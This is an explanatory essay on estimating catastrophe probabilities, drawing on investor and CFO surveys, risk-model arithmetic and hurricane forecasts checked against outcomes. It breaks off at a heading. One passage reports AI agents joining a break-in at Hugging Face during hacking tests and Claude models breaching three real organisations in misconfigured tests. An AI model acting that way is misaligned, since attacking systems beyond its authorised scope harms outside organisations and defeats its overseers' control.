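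The wording of the question is probably not the main cause of the high answers, though it might frighten people because it contains the word "catastrophic" and the dates of two famous crashes. In 2016 the researchers randomly assigned different versions of the question to 500 people recruited online. Removing "catastrophic" and replacing "crash" with "decline" made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the two dates with a fall "of 20%". However, the online recruits were not the wealthy investors of the main survey.

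Bad news seems to affect investors' crash estimates more than good news does. Kim reports that after the market had fallen, investors gave higher crash probabilities when press articles about it were more negative, while positive articles had no effect. Goetzmann and colleagues used a language model to score the emotional tone of comments on respondents' questionnaires. When the tone was one standard deviation gloomier, the stated crash probability exceeded the one implied by option prices by a further 2.7 percentage points, or by 5.4 points if the language was also unusually intense. This link alone doesn't show that mood drives the estimates, because an investor who expects a crash for good reasons will also write gloomy comments.

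Earthquakes provide a cleaner test, since a small tremor in California gives almost no information about share prices. About 6% of respondents had experienced a minor or moderate earthquake within 30 miles during the previous 30 days, and these investors gave higher crash probabilities. The probabilities were also linked to large lottery wins nearby and to excess deaths from Covid-19, and the direction depended on whether the news was good or bad. The Covid-19 result is less convincing than the earthquake one, because a pandemic can also hurt companies.

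### Finance chiefs and the range of returns

Unlike the investors in Shiller's survey, who overestimate the chance of an extreme day, chief financial officers underestimate the chance of an extreme year. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, showed this using 40 quarterly surveys by Duke University between June 2001 and March 2011. Executives gave three numbers for the S&P 500's return over the next year: the return they expected, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would be lower, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. The low and high figures form an 80% interval, so if the executives were calibrated, the actual return would fall inside their intervals 80% of the time.

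The researchers collected 13,346 such forecasts, and the actual market result fell within 36.3% of the intervals. The table splits the surveys by the VIX, an index of how much option traders expect share prices to move.

| Surveys | Return below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from calibrated forecasters | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All 40 surveys | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
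| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The first column matters most for catastrophe. Returns that the executives had given a 10% chance happened about three times as often as they expected, and four times as often when investors were nervous. The executives lowered the bottom of their intervals then, but not by nearly enough.

The executives' intervals were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns from 1950 to 2011 covered 42.2 points. The average executive expected a return of 5.8%, and the researchers calculated an average standard deviation of 5.5 points from the intervals. On a bell curve with those values, a loss of more than 13.4% has a chance of roughly 1 in 4,000. In the historical data, losses that large occurred in 1 of every 10 years. The executives never stated the 1 in 4,000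 probability, and many would probably reject it, but a bank that fed their intervals into a standard risk model would get a similar number.

The 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten years of returns, including the 2008 crash, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ben-David and colleagues accounted for the overlap between forecasts and estimated a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. The shortfall from 80% is more than five times that, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. They also cite a Japanese study that found the same rate, 36.3%, among chief executives between 2000 and 2011.

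Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals either. In one survey, the researchers asked how many years $1 would take to become $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it without a calculator. Those who did badly on this question did not give noticeably narrower intervals.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed finance chiefs who repeatedly forecast market returns over 12 years. The executives widened their intervals after market returns fell outside them, but the intervals remained far too narrow.

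The contrast with Shiller's investors may come partly from the form of the question, which also affects AI researchers' answers in surveys about their field. Shiller describes a disaster and asks for its probability, while the Duke researchers give a probability and ask how bad the outcome could be. The respondents also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question. It does show that a simple correction, such as dividing every executive's estimate of disaster by ten, wouldn't work.

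### The Bank of England's survey of risk managers

The Bank of England uses its Systemic Risk Survey to ask financial firms about a catastrophe in their own industry. Twice a year, executives in charge of risk or treasury at banks, insurers, funds and other large companies assess the probability of a "high-impact event" in the UK financial system. They choose from verbal levels between "very high" and "very low" (Bank of England, 2025), so the survey doesn't collect numerical probabilities.

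The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) covers the latest round, held between 19 January and 16 February 2026. Of the 57 firms, 23% considered the probability high over the next 12 months, 47% medium and 30% low or very low. The Bank also combines the answers into a balance, counting "very high" as 1, "high" as 0.5, "medium" as 0, "low" as −0.5 and "very low" as −1. The 2026 balance was −5.3%, which can't be a probability because it is negative.

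Journalists can mistake shares of respondents for probabilities. RTTNews' *Economic Downturn, Sovereign Risk Major Threats To Financial System* reported that the "perceived probabilities" of a high-impact event had fallen to 8% in the short term and 24% between one and three years ahead. These were probably the shares of respondents who answered "high" or "very high". If so, a bank that set aside capital against an 8% chance of a crisis would be relying on a probability that no respondent had given.

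The Bank's tables compare each round of answers with earlier rounds, but not with later events. The most extreme readings, and one taken just before a shock, still show what data someone scoring the answers would have.

| Survey | Reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | Lowest perceived probability, over both 12 months and 1–3 years | A quiet year, then the Brexit referendum in June 2016 |
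| Second half of 2019 | Highest perceived probability over 12 months | The market panic of March 2020 |
| Second half of 2021 | Highest confidence in the system over three years | The crisis in UK government bonds in September 2022 |
| Second half of 2022 | Highest perceived probability over 1–3 years | No UK banking crisis, but a brief market shock over US tariffs in April 2025 |
| First half of 2025 | 24% answered "high" or "very high" over 12 months | The same tariff shock, five weeks after the survey closed |

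The 2019 reading may have been right by coincidence. Alarm was at its highest within months of the worst market panic in a decade, but the virus was still unknown to the public, and respondents were more likely worried about Britain leaving the EU without a deal. The 2021 reading looks like a failure, since firms were at their most confident less than a year before the Bank had to buy government bonds to protect pension funds. These five readings were chosen for being notable, so settling whether the survey can tell dangerous periods from safer ones would require scoring every round since 2008.

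Checking these forecasts against outcomes requires first deciding what counts as a high-impact event. In early 2026, 95% of firms named geopolitical risk among their five main concerns, and 84% considered it one of the most likely to materialise, both records. In July the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that geopolitical developments had materially affected the global risk environment but that the UK financial system had remained resilient, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). The firms were therefore right if any serious shock counts as a high-impact event, but too pessimistic if the shock must also damage the financial system.

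News affects these answers too. In the second half of 2022, when UK inflation peaked, 72% of firms listed inflation among their five main risks, but only 2% did by 2026. Over the same period, the share naming pandemics fell from 31% to zero, while the share naming AI rose from zero to 32%, mostly because of worries about high share prices and unemployment. The Bank of England lets each firm name only five risks, so pandemics can disappear from the results because newer risks take their place, even if risk managers still consider another pandemic possible.

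### Who was asked

People choose whether to answer these surveys, which could distort all of the results. The Duke researchers wrote to 2,000 to 3,000 finance officers each quarter, and only 5–8% usually replied. Ben-David and colleagues looked for signs that overconfident or optimistic executives were more likely to take part and found none. Larger companies were overrepresented, but 38.0% of returns fell inside their finance chiefs' intervals, against 34.2% for smaller companies, so a more representative sample would probably have done slightly worse.

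The Bank of England had a much better response rate, 66% in 2026, but so few firms take part that a single firm's answer changes a result by almost two percentage points. The share that considered AI one of the most likely risks to materialise rose from 2% (one firm) in early 2025 to 14% (eight firms) a year later. The Bank also gives a small fund's response the same weight as a large bank's.

People's jobs influence what they worry about. Economic downturn ranked 11th over two years among all respondents to the global risks survey, but the World Economic Forum reports that it was a particular concern for those in government and the private sector. The ranking could have been different if the organisers had invited more executives and fewer academics. The World Economic Forum also runs a separate survey of more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, but it asks them about threats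 to their own country over the next two years, so their answers, though more numerous, can't confirm what the 1,302 respondents to the global risks survey said about the world.

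## How can a prediction or projection be turned into a probability?

If a prediction doesn't include a probability, no formula can derive one from it, so a forecaster has to start from how often similar events happen and then decide how far the prediction should move that figure. She also has to adjust for any difference between the period the prediction covers and the period she is asking about, and estimate how often the predicted event would lead to a catastrophe. Nobody appears to have measured these inputs for Gartner's prediction of an AI-caused shutdown in a G20 country by 2028, but the illustrative values used here give a probability of about 6% for the shutdown and about 0.06% for a catastrophe.

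### The event and its base rate

The forecaster first needs a version of the prediction that a stranger could judge. Gartner's examples of what misconfigured AI could compromise include manufacturing plants, so a stopped car factory might count as a shutdown. A stricter version could require that:

- a mistake in the settings, data or updates of an AI system causes the shutdown, and an attack does not;
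- at least a million people lose electricity, water or phone service for at least an hour;
- it happens in one of the 19 countries in the G20 before 1 January 2028;
- an official investigation confirms the cause by the end of 2029.

Each of these thresholds is a choice, and looser ones would raise the probability.

Next she needs a reference class, and can start with all large outages. Suppose G20 countries have ten outages of the required size during the period, and misconfigured AI causes 1 in 500 large outages. The expected number of qualifying shutdowns is then 0.02, which gives a base rate of about 2%. She could check the figure of ten against grid operators' records, but the 1 in 500 is a guess. If the true share were 1 in 2,000, the base rate would be 0.5%, and if it were 1 in 100, about 10%.

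### How much a warning should count

The strength of Gartner's warning as evidence depends on how often the firm warns of disasters that happen and how often it warns of disasters that don't. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if Gartner warned of 60% of the disasters that happen and 20% of those that don't, the ratio would be 3.

Now imagine 1,000 possible disasters, each with a base rate of 2%. Twenty of them happen, and Gartner warned of 12. The other 980 do not happen, but Gartner warned of 196 of those too. Of its 208 warnings, 12 came true, or 5.8%. The same calculation is shorter in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

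odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio = 2/98 × 3 = 6/98

Odds of 6 to 98 are a probability of 6/104, which is again 5.8%. The next table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

| Base rate | Ratio of 1 (the warning is worthless) | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 52.6% |

For rare events, false alarms matter more than misses. If Gartner warned of every disaster that happened, instead of 60%, the ratio would rise to 5 and the probability to only 9%. If it still missed 40% but cut its false alarm rate from 20% to 2%, the ratio would be 30 and the probability 38%.

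The false alarm rate is the harder of the two to measure because it requires a list of disasters that didn't happen but that Gartner might have warned about, and that list could be extended indefinitely. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already raised her base rate because power companies are giving AI more control, and Gartner issued its warning for the same reason, the warning adds little new information and should have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

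Gartner's 71% hit rate on its ordinary predictions can't supply the missing ratio, because the hit rate also depends on how likely the predicted events were in the first place. A 71% hit rate implies a ratio of about 2.4 if half of the events would normally have happened, but a ratio of 1 if 71% would have, which means the predictions added no information. A client who gave the G20 shutdown a 71% chance would be assuming that a warning from Gartner multiplies the odds by 120.

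### When the technology changes

Incidents in 2026 show how quickly a reference class can go out of date. At the start of the year, a forecaster looking for AI systems that had broken into outside organisations on their own initiative would have found hardly any. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

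Neither incident shut down national infrastructure. Anthropic's resembles the event Gartner predicted in its cause, since people had set up the tests wrongly, but not in its effect. A forecaster would include it and raise her base rate if she defined her reference class by cause, but would still have no cases if she defined it by effect.

That empty record is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the years in it come from a time when few operators let AI control anything important. The 2026 rate of incidents may not last, as AI companies could tighten their controls. With so little evidence to decide between the classes, she should publish a result for each. With a ratio of 3, the base rates in the table give results from 1.5% to 25%, and publishing that range is more honest than publishing only 6%.

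### Converting periods

A base rate has to cover the same period as the prediction. If an event is equally likely in every year, a probability p over n years corresponds to a yearly probability of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

so 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut fails for large probabilities. A 90% chance over ten years is 20.6% a year, not 9%.

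Gartner published its prediction on 12 February 2026. If "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, the prediction covers about 1.9 years, and 5.8% over that period is equivalent to 3.1% a year. If it means by the end of 2028, the same yearly rate gives 8.7%. The probability should also fall as time passes without a shutdown. By early October 2026, only 15 months remained on the shorter reading, so the probability had fallen to 3.8%.

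A constant rate is a bad assumption when the danger is growing. Suppose operators give AI more control each year and the rate of catastrophe doubles annually, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is still 10%. The chance is then about 0.01% in the first year and 5.1% in the tenth. An operator who assumed a constant rate would plan for 1.05% every year, and would be overprepared at first and badly underprepared later. The assumption is also bad for events that cluster, such as earthquakes and bank failures, where one event makes another more likely for a while.

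The assumption can cause an even larger error when the forecaster is unsure whether the danger exists. Suppose her ten-year forecast is 10% because she thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that a widely used AI control system has a serious flaw, which would certainly show itself within ten years. Ten safe years would rule out the flaw, so her probability for the whole century is also 10%. Someone who assumed a constant rate would calculate 65% for the century.

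### From a shutdown to a catastrophe

A shutdown that left a million people without power for an hour would fulfil the stricter version of Gartner's prediction, but few people would call it a catastrophe. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the forecaster also needs a threshold for catastrophe and the share of qualifying shutdowns that would cross it. If a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths, and 1 in 100 qualifying shutdowns is that deadly (both figures are again illustrative), the probability is 5.8% × 1%, or 0.058% (about 1 in 1,700). Reporting 5.8% as the chance of catastrophe would overstate it a hundredfold.

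Past blackouts are an imperfect guide to the 1 in 100 because operators in several regions may buy the same AI system. A faulty update could then cut off all those regions at once and make it harder for neighbours to help. The forecaster might reasonably use a higher share than the historical one, but that would also be a guess.

### How errors multiply

The 0.058% comes from multiplying several estimates, so their errors multiply too. If each of ten estimates is 20% too high, their product is more than six times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, but one person who makes all ten estimates may be too pessimistic or too optimistic in every one.

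*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed examples of such chains. The researchers, mainly at the nonprofit SaferAI, built nine models of cyber attacks to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. Each model starts from a baseline without AI. In the one they publish in full, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The researchers multiply four inputs to get the expected yearly loss.

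| Input | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% (held fixed here) | 6.4% | 6.4% (held fixed here) |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m |
| Yearly loss | $1.7m | $102m | $2.4bn |

Each input's low estimate is meant to have a 5% chance of being too high, and its high estimate a 5% chance of being too low. Multiplying all the low estimates together, and then all the high ones, gives losses that differ by a factor of more than 1,400. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and if their errors are independent, the middle 90% of outcomes would span a factor of roughly 90. Murray and colleagues account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input thousands of times and records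 the results.

Several of the inputs were themselves calculated by multiplying estimates. The researchers arrived at ten groups by first assuming that there are 700 ransomware "affiliates", criminals who rent their software from larger gangs. They assumed that about a third of these are groups of the right size, and rounded the result to 200. They then assumed that 40% attack businesses of the right size, that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% get in through a software vulnerability. They admit that the evidence for the share that both steal and encrypt data is unclear, and their high estimate uses 70% instead. That change alone would raise the number of groups from about 9 to about 16, and the yearly loss by three quarters.

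The chance of success is the product of more probabilities, because an attacker must complete eleven steps. For four of these steps, the researchers estimate a 65% chance of spreading through the victim's network, 90% of collecting the data, 90% of keeping control of the malicious software and 80% of doing the final damage. Multiplying these gives 42%, or 18% with their low estimates and 68% with their high ones.

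The steps also depend on each other. A business with poor security at the first step probably has poor security at the next, so an attacker who gets in is more likely than average to get further. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success have an 11% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but an 80% chance if the same weakness decides all ten. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate the chance of each step assuming the attacker had completed the previous one. This helps, though experts may find it hard to do in their heads.

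The product of a chain is worth checking against whatever data exist. The model implies about 13 successful attacks per group each year (200 × 6.4%). But the researchers also cite sources suggesting three or four successful attacks per person, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten. One of the inputs may be too low, or the sources may count easier attacks.

The largest disagreement was over the effect of AI. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for the ransomware model, as did a language model playing five different experts. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' and the language model's figures for the added risk could differ more than tenfold. The other eight risk models rely on the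 language model alone, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The method still has an advantage over a single guess at the total, because critics can see which input they dispute. A sceptic who thinks there are 40 groups can change that number and keep the rest. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage would be easy to check against later losses, whereas nobody can refute a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". They acknowledge that, as critics of similar methods have argued, high confidence in a conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. To be 95% sure that ten independent claims are all true, someone has to be 99.5% sure of each.

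They believe stating a range for each input and simulating the total largely solves this, but it does so only if the ranges are wide enough. A simulation built on ranges as narrow as those finance chiefs gave in Duke University's surveys would produce far too narrow a range for the total.

### Average losses and extreme losses

The $102 million is an average, and a projected average does not determine the chance of an extreme year. To see why, take two imaginary kinds of risk, each with an average yearly loss of $100 million. With x as the loss in millions of dollars, the chance of a loss above x is

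thin-tailed risk: e^(−x/100)

fat-tailed risk: (33.3/x)^1.5, for x above 33.3

A fat-tailed risk is one where extreme losses, though rare, are common enough to make up a large part of the average.

| | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100m | $100m |
| Chance of a loss above $200m | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Chance of a loss above $1bn | 0.0045% | 0.61% |
| Chance of a loss above $10bn | effectively zero | 0.019% |

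The fat-tailed risk looks safer in most years because losses above $200 million happen half as often, but a loss above $1 billion is more than 130 times as likely. Someone who knows only that the average is $100 million can conclude that the chance of losing $1 billion or more is at most 10%, since a higher chance would push the average above $100 million, but she can't tell where between zero and 10% it lies. For the same reason, Swiss Re Institute could not have derived its 10% chance of a peak year from its trend line and needed a catastrophe model.

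Murray and colleagues recognise this limit in their cyber models. They expect the damage per attack to be fat-tailed, and suggest modelling the extremes separately rather than relying on experts to account for them when estimating an average. They also think decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

### Are event probabilities any use for catastrophes?

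The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks that even a good probability of exceeding a threshold can mislead. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if the possible fall is large enough. For example, if a hypothetical market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, it will probably rise, but the average change is a loss of 2.3%.

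Taleb applies the same reasoning to disasters. Giving a "collapse" a 5% chance treats all collapses as equally bad, but their sizes vary enormously, and fat-tailed ones have no typical size. For the thin-tailed risk in the table, losses above $1 billion average $1.1 billion, so the threshold is a good guide to the damage. For the fat-tailed risk, losses above $1 billion average $3 billion, and losses above $10 billion average $30 billion.

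This became a dispute with Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments score people on whether defined events happen. Taleb and two co-authors criticised the use of such forecasts for pandemics and other fat-tailed risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied in *False dichotomy alert* (2022), and Taleb, Richman and colleagues answered in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). By Taleb and colleagues' account, Tetlock's side argued that forecasters don't have to choose between event probabilities and full distributions, and that tournament forecasts can provide information about extreme risks. Tetlock's side also cited a 2013 paper by Taleb and Tetlock as saying that the two approaches complement each other, but Taleb says the paper states the opposite.

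The mathematical core of the reply is a formula. Write P(x) for the chance that the loss exceeds x, and K for the threshold in the forecast. The part of the average loss that comes from losses above K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

A single event forecast supplies only the first term. With a threshold of $1 billion, that term is about $45,000 of the $50,000 in expected annual damage from the thin-tailed risk, so little is missing. For the fat-tailed risk, it is $6.1 million of $18.3 million, so a decision-maker who relied on it would ignore two thirds of the expected damage.

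But Tetlock's side can also use the formula in its defence, because the missing term consists entirely of event probabilities at higher thresholds. Forecasters could estimate the chance of losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and their answers would trace much of the curve. In the fat-tailed example, only a tenth of the missing term lies beyond $100 billion. Taleb would answer that an exact match needs infinitely many such forecasts. He and his colleagues also estimate that the tail index, which is 1.5 in the example, is well below 1 for pandemics and wars. A smaller index means a fatter tail, and at 1 or below the average loss is infinite unless something caps the losses, so forecasts at a few thresholds can't approximate it.

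When the tail is fat, a small error in a probability also produces a large error in the estimated size of an event. Suppose a government prepares for a pandemic of the size that forecasters give a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, but the true chance of exceeding any given size is twice what they forecast. If the tail index is 0.5, the government should have prepared for a pandemic four times as large. If the index is 1.5, which means a thinner tail, it should have prepared for one 1.6 times as large.

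The two sides also argued about whose methods work in practice, though neither side's challenge settles the mathematical question. Tetlock's side challenged Taleb to be as open about how his strategy for insuring against market crashes had performed as they were about their forecasts. Taleb and colleagues replied that judging a mathematical claim by one track record is unscientific, and asked why good forecasters weren't rich.

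Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive on fat-tailed losses than in their general dismissal of event forecasts. An insurer that had promised to pay $10 billion if a conflict broke out in the South China Sea would expect to pay $200 million more if the estimated chance were refined from 15% to 17%, a change whose practical value they question. Their objection is also weaker for human extinction, where no greater loss is possible beyond the threshold, although the probability may be just as hard to estimate.

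### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. A report that calculates the risk gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

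P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report argues that a catastrophe has a 1 in a billion chance. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 arguments that look this solid has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1 in a million to the overall probability (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), while the possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about 1 in a billion. The reader's probability should therefore be about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

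A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

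Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument by separating its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculations predict the asteroid's path. Any of the three can fail. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones, although nothing was wrong with the theory of gravity.

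A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but a stated risk of 1 in a billion can be too high by at most 1 in a billion, while it can be too low by much more. The adjustment hardly changes larger probabilities. With the same two 1-in-1,000 figures, the 5.8% probability of a G20 shutdown would stay at 5.8%.

It matters more for the 0.058% chance of a catastrophe, which depends on much less reliable reasoning. If that reasoning has a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 1%, the overall probability rises to 0.15%. If the chance would instead be 0.01%, the overall probability falls slightly, to 0.053%. The result depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest term to estimate. A campaigner could make almost any small risk look alarming by choosing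 a high value for this term.

Adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses helps more than estimating that term more carefully. If two independent arguments both put the risk at 1 in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the reader's probability drops from about 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. Two reports that rely on the same theory or data would be much less reassuring, because one mistake could undermine both.

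## What happened when expert estimates of disaster risk met the outcomes?

Where people have compared estimates of disaster risk with outcomes, they have found large errors in both directions. Three firms that model hurricane losses for insurers projected $60–68 billion of insured losses in the United States for 2006–2010, but actual losses were about $15 billion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a rating agency assumed that about 1 in 200 of one class of mortgage securities would default within three years, but more than half of the securities in that class did.

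These comparisons were possible because many similar events could be pooled, the rules for counting them were written down, and someone with money at stake kept the figures. Estimates of an extreme cyber loss also have written thresholds and people with money at stake, but no loss of that size has happened yet.

### Why three firms left the long-term average

A hurricane catastrophe model contains thousands of simulated storms, each with a yearly probability. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every location, the damage to buildings and the cost to insurers. Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007) explain in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* that modellers traditionally set the probabilities to match the average hurricane frequency since about 1900. From 1900 to 2005, an average of 1.7 hurricanes a year struck the US coast, including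 about 0.7 major hurricanes, which have winds of at least 111 miles per hour.

That average looked out of date after 2005. Hurricanes had struck 2.4 times a year since 1995, twice as often as between 1970 and 1994, and the 2004 and 2005 seasons had cost insurers more than $80 billion. Lonfat and colleagues mention a forecast from 2000, based on the historical record, that gave less than a 3% chance of 15 or more landfalls in five years. There were twelve in the 2004 and 2005 seasons alone. Scientists disagreed about whether a natural cycle or global warming had caused the increase, but most expected Atlantic hurricane activity to stay high for at least a decade.

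In 2006 the three main modelling firms, AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), introduced hurricane models for the next five years. That period covers most insurance contracts. It is also about as long as one cycle of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, so some of the yearly swings in hurricane activity should cancel out. AIR relied on a statistical forecast of sea temperatures, while RMS asked a panel of scientists.

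### How the panel's judgments entered the model

RMS brought the hurricane scientists Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders together in Bermuda in October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina. Lonfat and colleagues, who all worked for RMS, describe how the firm turned the scientists' opinions into numbers.

The scientists began by estimating the annual number of hurricanes in the whole Atlantic. They agreed to weight the average since 1995 at 90% and the average since 1950 at 10%, which gave 8.2 hurricanes a year, 3.9 of them major.

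Each scientist gave the probability that the rate of storms reaching the US coast would exceed certain levels, such as the averages since 1900 and since 1995. RMS converted these probabilities into yearly rates by assuming a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. For example, a hypothetical estimate of a 50% chance of more than ten landfalls in five years implies a rate of about 2.1 a year. RMS then averaged the four scientists' rates and got 2.1 landfalls a year, 0.9 of them major. Giving more weight to the more confident scientists changed the result by only a few percent.

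RMS checked the panel's estimate of 0.9 major hurricane landfalls a year on the US coast by multiplying the 3.9 major hurricanes expected in the Atlantic by 27%, the long-term share that reach the coast at that strength. The result was about one a year, close to the panel's estimate. But the share had been only about 10% from 1995 to 2003, which would have given 0.4. The check was also not independent evidence, because the 3.9 came from the same panel.

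RMS staff then spread the extra storms over different tracks and regions and ran the model again. Modeled landfalls rose by about a quarter, but expected losses rose by more because the increase was largest for major hurricanes, which cause about 85% of all hurricane damage (Pielke 2009, *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*). Insurance Journal reported RMS's announcement that expected annual losses would be 40% higher in Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast and 25–30% higher further north. The increase in the southern regions was close to 50% against an older baseline that left out 2004 and 2005. Critics later tested the figure of 40% for the whole country.

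RMS's published account differs from some of the scientists' recollections. Lonfat and colleagues report that the individual estimates varied by about 10% for all hurricanes and less than 5% for major ones. Pielke, a professor of environmental studies who later joined one of RMS's panels, quotes a *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* investigation which reported that the four estimates were similar only in being above the historical average. Elsner told the newspaper that "we were just winging it". He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested they were shifting north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. Lonfat and colleagues confirm that the meeting left regional questions for later. RMS replied that Elsner had not challenged its regional rates after the meeting, according to Digital Insurance's *RMS Reacts to Charges of Faulty Cat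 Models*.

The newspaper also reported that all four scientists already believed hurricane activity was rising. RMS (2007) told insurance regulators that the combined judgment of many experts deserves more confidence than the judgment of one. That is true only if the experts' errors are at least partly independent, and four people who share a view of the climate may all make the same error.

### What the hurricanes did

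Karen Clark, who founded AIR and later ran her own consultancy, checked all three firms' forecasts after the 2008 season. Her review, published in a Society of Actuaries newsletter (2009), added each firm's percentage increase to a long-term average of $10 billion a year in insured losses. RMS's 40% increase gave $14 billion a year. AIR's increase was 40% for 2006 and 16% afterwards. She compared the totals with losses recorded by Property Claim Services, an industry data firm, and repeated the comparison after 2010. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives the five-year figures.

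| Insured US hurricane losses | 2006–2008 | 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | $30.0bn | $50.0bn |
| AIR | $37.2bn | $60.4bn |
| EQECAT | $40.8bn | $68.2bn |
| RMS | $42.0bn | $67.2bn |
| Actual | $13.3bn | $15.2bn |

Clark warned after three years that it was too early for firm conclusions. One bad season could have changed the result, and all of the $13.3 billion in losses came from 2008. According to Insurance Journal, she estimated that losses could still reach 40% above average if the next two years both resembled 2004, or if there were another Katrina. Instead, losses in 2009 and 2010 together came to less than $2 billion. She concluded in her report on the full five years that the models had shown no skill in projecting near-term losses (quoted in Pielke 2011, *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*).

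The long-term average was also too high, by $34.8 billion over the five years, compared with $52 billion for RMS. Two thirds of RMS's error therefore came from a quiet period that the long-term average did not predict either. The other $17.2 billion came from replacing that average with the five-year view.

Pielke compared landfalls as well as losses. Landfalls are a fairer test of the panel because the scientists had estimated storms, not dollars. From 2006 to 2008, an average of 1.3 hurricanes a year struck the United States, and none was major. The historical average he used was 1.5 a year, including 0.6 major hurricanes, and RMS had forecast 2.1, including 0.9 major ones. He calculated that RMS could beat the historical average over the full five years only if seven hurricanes struck in 2009 and 2010, five of them major. No hurricanes struck the United States in those two years.

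The lack of major landfalls from 2006 to 2010 is evidence against the panel's forecast, but far from proof that it was wrong. At RMS's rate of 0.9 major landfalls a year, the chance of having none in five years is 1.1%. At the unrounded historical rate of 0.66, it is 3.7%. The outcome was unlikely at either rate, but 3.3 times as likely at the historical one. Someone who considered the two rates equally plausible in 2006 should therefore, by the end of 2010, have given the historical rate a 77% chance of being the better of the two.

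### The firms' defence

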